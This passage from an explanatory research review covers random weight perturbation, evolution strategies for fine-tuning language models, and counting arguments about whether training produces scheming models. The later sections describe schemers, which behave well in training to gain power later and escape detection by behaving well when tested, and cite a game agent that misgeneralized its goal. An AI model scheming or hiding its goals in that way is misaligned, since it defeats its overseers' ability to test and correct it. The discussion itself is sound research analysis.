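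To exploit this, they drew up to 5,000 noisy copies, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and let these vote on each answer. The method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same training compute, but the comparison favors the voting method because the models trained by reinforcement learning usually answered only once. Some of the gain was also superficial: for a 3-billion-weight model on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points came from putting correct answers into the required format and 12.3 from solving more problems.

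Wherever the gradient for a task is not zero, half of all sufficiently small random steps improve that task, which helps explain the high share of improvements. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko calculate that, as long as the loss is nearly linear, the best of N noisy copies improves on the original by about σ‖g‖√(2 ln N) for large N, and by 3.7σ‖g‖ for N = 5,000. The number of weights again does not appear in the formula. Selecting for one task also has no average effect on another whose gradient is perpendicular, so in that case choosing copies that are good at math would not by itself weaken refusal.

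The size of the nearly linear range depends on the model and the task. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that on Qwen2.5-0.5B, first-order effects dominated at about σ = 0.0001 and curvature made larger noise destructive. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B held up under noise a hundred times as large.

### Do the gains come from the weights?

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then got similar ones without changing any weights. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. They made each version of the model by adding a random number to each token's score, using the same numbers for every input, and then selected and combined the best versions as before.

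The table gives their accuracy in percent for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Countdown problems require an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. MATH-500 and OlympiadBench contain harder math problems, and MBPP contains programming tasks. The last column gives the accuracy of ordinary random sampling from the original model with a majority vote but no selection.

| Task | Original | Noisy weights | Random token preferences | Sampling and voting |
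|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

For this model, most of the improvement came from generating varied answers and taking a vote. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose unfiltered answers were often wrong.

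Dufour and colleagues also argue that noise in the weights acts mainly through first-order changes in the token scores. A linear approximation reproduced 90 percent of the changes in the top-ranked token at σ = 0.001, but only 25 percent at σ = 0.006. The argument is therefore much weaker at σ = 0.005, which Gan and Isola used to measure how common improvements are. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that useful structure may still exist near the original weights.

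That structure may be limited to certain tasks. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models, scoring 20 noisy copies a second time in each case. On average, 20 percent of these copies counted as experts on GSM8K, but only 1.3 percent did on nine other behaviors. For those nine, the search found experts in 12 of the 162 model-behavior pairs.

### Learning from copies that are all worse

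Evolution strategies combine many random steps into one useful step. In each round, the method adds noise to N copies of the model and scores them. It then moves the original weights by

(a/N)·Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where εᵢ is the noise vector of copy i before scaling by σ, Zᵢ is its score minus the average, in standard deviations, and a sets the step size.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this method to fine-tune all the weights of models with up to 8 billion weights. They needed only 30 copies, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for much smaller models. On Countdown, accuracy rose from 10.0 to 60.5 percent for a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and from 8.1 to 61.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The best reinforcement learning results for the same models were 32.5 and 51.3 percent, respectively.

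Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that a model can keep improving even when nearly every noisy copy scores worse than the original. In their analysis of a linear reward, the update has an average component of length *a* along the gradient and a random part of length *a*√(*d*/*N*), where *d* is the number of weights and *N* is the number of copies. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the random part is about 15,000 times as long as the component along the gradient.

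The update still helps because averaging shrinks the damage from curvature. This damage is proportional to σ² for a single copy and to a²/N for the update. With the paper's settings of σ = 0.001, a = 0.0005 and N = 30, the update's damage is 120 times smaller. All 30 copies can therefore be worse than the original even when the update computed from their relative scores improves it.

### Does low effective dimension explain this?

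Gan and Isola suggest that random search works because only a few directions matter for each task. The first-order calculation holds without this assumption, since σ‖g‖ depends on the gradient's norm and not on how many weights it involves. But the assumption could explain why such long random steps do so little harm. If only k directions have appreciable curvature q, the average damage is ½σ²kq, rather than the ½σ²dq it would be if all d directions had that curvature.

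The training runs of Dailey and colleagues support this. Over 500 updates, the random parts add up to a length of about 170 and the useful parts to at most about 0.25. The models kept improving anyway, so most of the random movement must have been nearly irrelevant to the task.

Earlier evidence comes from *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020), which reports that fine-tuning within a low-dimensional set of weight changes can work as well as fine-tuning all the weights. One explanation is that good solutions form a huge flat set. If a solution has to satisfy only k conditions, a random subspace with slightly more than k dimensions will usually contain one, however large d is.

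Direct measurements are less conclusive. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that task gradients varied in only two to eight directions in a small model. But a few dozen gradients span at most a few dozen directions, so they look low-dimensional even when they are random. To account for this in larger models, the researchers repeated the measurement with random vectors of the same length as the gradients. The real gradients had a clearly lower effective dimension than the random vectors in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, but not in the 7-billion-weight model. Springer and colleagues' estimate of the sensitive directions calls for similar caution because it was based on 100 responses.

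### Counting arguments about learned goals

The success of random search depends on how much of the nearby weight space improves performance on a task. Some arguments about AI risk instead depend on how much of the whole space corresponds to each goal a model might learn. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives their general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

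Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming contains the best-known example. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because this serves some other goal, such as gaining power later. Many goals could motivate this, but few would make a model behave well for the intended reasons. The argument is that if training cannot distinguish between these models, it will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that by the same reasoning, neural networks should always overfit. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks usually generalize well. The count is misleading because training does not choose uniformly among functions. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the counting argument to the creationist claim that evolution could not find working proteins because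 almost all amino acid sequences are useless.

Defenders also have a weaker version, which Carlsmith calls the hazy counting argument, that does not assume a uniform choice. They argue that if many kinds of goals would produce good behavior in training, and nobody knows which kind training favors, we should give schemers a substantial probability. Critics answer that the same reasoning would have predicted overfitting. One reply is that expecting overfitting was reasonable until researchers, after decades of work, found methods that generalize well. Nobody has a comparable record of preventing scheming, which is also harder to detect than overfitting because a schemer would behave well when tested.

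Each side would have to establish how much volume the intended goal has in weight space compared with the alternatives. Suppose one intended goal and 1,000 unintended ones fit the training data equally well. If training were equally likely to produce each, the intended goal would have a probability of 0.1 percent. But if each network's probability is proportional to its volume in weight space, and the intended goal has 2²⁰ times the volume of each alternative, its probability is 99.9 percent. If it has a thousandth of the volume of each alternative, its probability is one in a million. Having 1,000 alternatives offsets a volume ratio of only about 2¹⁰, and the volumes of different networks can differ by far more than that.

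Belrose and Pope are therefore right that a count alone settles little, but their reply does not show that training favors the intended goal. If several goals lead to the same behavior on all examples of the kind used in training, a network that generalizes well to new examples of that kind could have learned any of them. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on video game levels where a coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right.

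### Estimating the volume around a trained network

For small networks, researchers can measure directly which functions training favors. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) describes training 10,000 to a million networks on the same data from different random starting weights and counting how often each set of predictions on test inputs appears. These frequencies broadly agreed with the probabilities that random weights fitting the training data would give the same predictions. Researchers cannot use this method for large language models, and it misses any function too rare to appear in the sample.

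Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use only one trained network to estimate the probability that weights drawn at random, for example from the distribution used before training, land in the region around it where behavior stays nearly the same. They measure the change in behavior by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output probabilities of the trained network and those of a network with the other weights. The negative logarithm of the estimated probability is a description length, so each halving of the probability adds one bit to the information needed to specify the network.

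High dimension makes the region's volume hard to estimate. The volume is proportional to the average of r(u)^d over random directions u, where d is the number of weights and r(u) is the distance from the trained network to the edge of the region in direction u. In a network with a million weights, a direction that extends 1 percent farther than another contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. A few exceptionally long directions therefore dominate the average, and random sampling usually underestimates the volume because it almost never finds them. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by using information from the optimizer to sample more often in directions where the network's behavior changes slowly.

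In experiments, networks that fit their training data but generalized badly had smaller estimated volumes than those that generalized well. This supports the view that training favors good generalization partly because networks that generalize well take up more of the weight space. It does not prove this, because gradient descent follows a path and may not reach regions in proportion to their volume. Each estimate also covers only the region around one network, and the same behavior may occur in many separate regions.

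The method is harder to apply to goals because the divergence depends on the inputs used to measure it. If a schemer and an honest model give the same outputs on all of those inputs, the method cannot distinguish them. To compare the volumes of two goals, researchers would need networks known to have each goal, and inputs on which those networks behave differently.
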